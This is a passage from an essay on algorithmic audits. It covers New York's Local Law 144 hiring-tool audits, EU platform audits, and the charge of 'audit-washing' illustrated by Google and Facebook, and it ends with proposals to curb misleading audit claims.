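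Access still matters. Researchers could work out the right answer for each face themselves, but nobody outside a company can tell from the résumé tool's scores alone which applicants were qualified. The effects of a recommender system on children are even harder to see from outside.

*Gender Shades* is also famous partly because it worked. Only some of the academic audits that Birhane and colleagues reviewed led to accountability. A fair comparison would be between the average outside audit, including those that companies ignored, and the average audit under each law, but nobody has the data for that.

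Each approach could borrow from the others. New York could publish every audit in one place and in a common format, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, so that applicants and journalists could compare employers. It could also adopt the European rule that a company must fix a problem or publicly justify not doing so. The Commission could have the same outside team run one simple test on every large platform each year and publish the results side by side. The test could, for example, check whether a new account belonging to a 13-year-old receives videos about self-harm.

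### The charge of audit-washing

The German Marshall Fund warned that a poor audit can give a company credit for good behaviour without changing what the company does, which the fund calls "audit-washing" by analogy with greenwashing. One example is forensic laboratories, whose audits of DNA software could satisfy a standard without limiting the software's use.

Google once submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company over its services several times during the period covered. The assessor had checked Google against the company's own goals, which are easier to meet than someone else's standard.

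Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 after pressure from Congress and campaigners. The auditors were independent enough to write a scathing 89-page final report in 2020, which criticised the company's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them. Rashad Robinson of the campaign group Color of Change warned that the recommendations would be "a road map without a vehicle" unless Facebook acted on them. This is a weaker example of audit-washing than the Google case because the report gave readers an accurate and unflattering picture of the company. The audit failed mainly because nobody could enforce its recommendations.

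The New York audits fit the charge more closely. One vendor advertised that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. An audit based entirely on test data marked every result green for "clear". One auditor said tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. An applicant who read such a claim might reasonably stop worrying, and a lawyer might decide that a case wasn't worth bringing.

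Auditors mostly accept the criticism of the law but defend the practice. One told Groves and colleagues that Local Law 144 was "the first pancake", which always turns out badly but has to be made before the better ones. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe the law's tests as a minimum and offer their experience to cities and states that want to write better laws. They work for Eticas, an audit firm, so they benefit if more places require audits. The New York department said in its defence that it had seen no widespread non-compliance, which is unconvincing because it had found one problem where the Comptroller found at least 17.

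The auditors' defence is stronger because the law made employers publish audits, which is how critics know that applicants' data was missing, that auditors used invented scores and that ratios were low. Without the law, vendors could have made the same claims about bias with no figures to check. But few job applicants will read a paper about missing data, and many more will see that a system "passed" its audit.

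A legislature could address this without waiting for better tests. It could bar employers and vendors from advertising an audit as proof of anything the auditor didn't test, and require them to disclose the share of applicants missing from the calculation wherever they mention the result. A vendor could still advertise that its tool had an impact ratio of 0.93, but would have to add, in the same size of type, that the auditor didn't know the race of 70% of the applicants.
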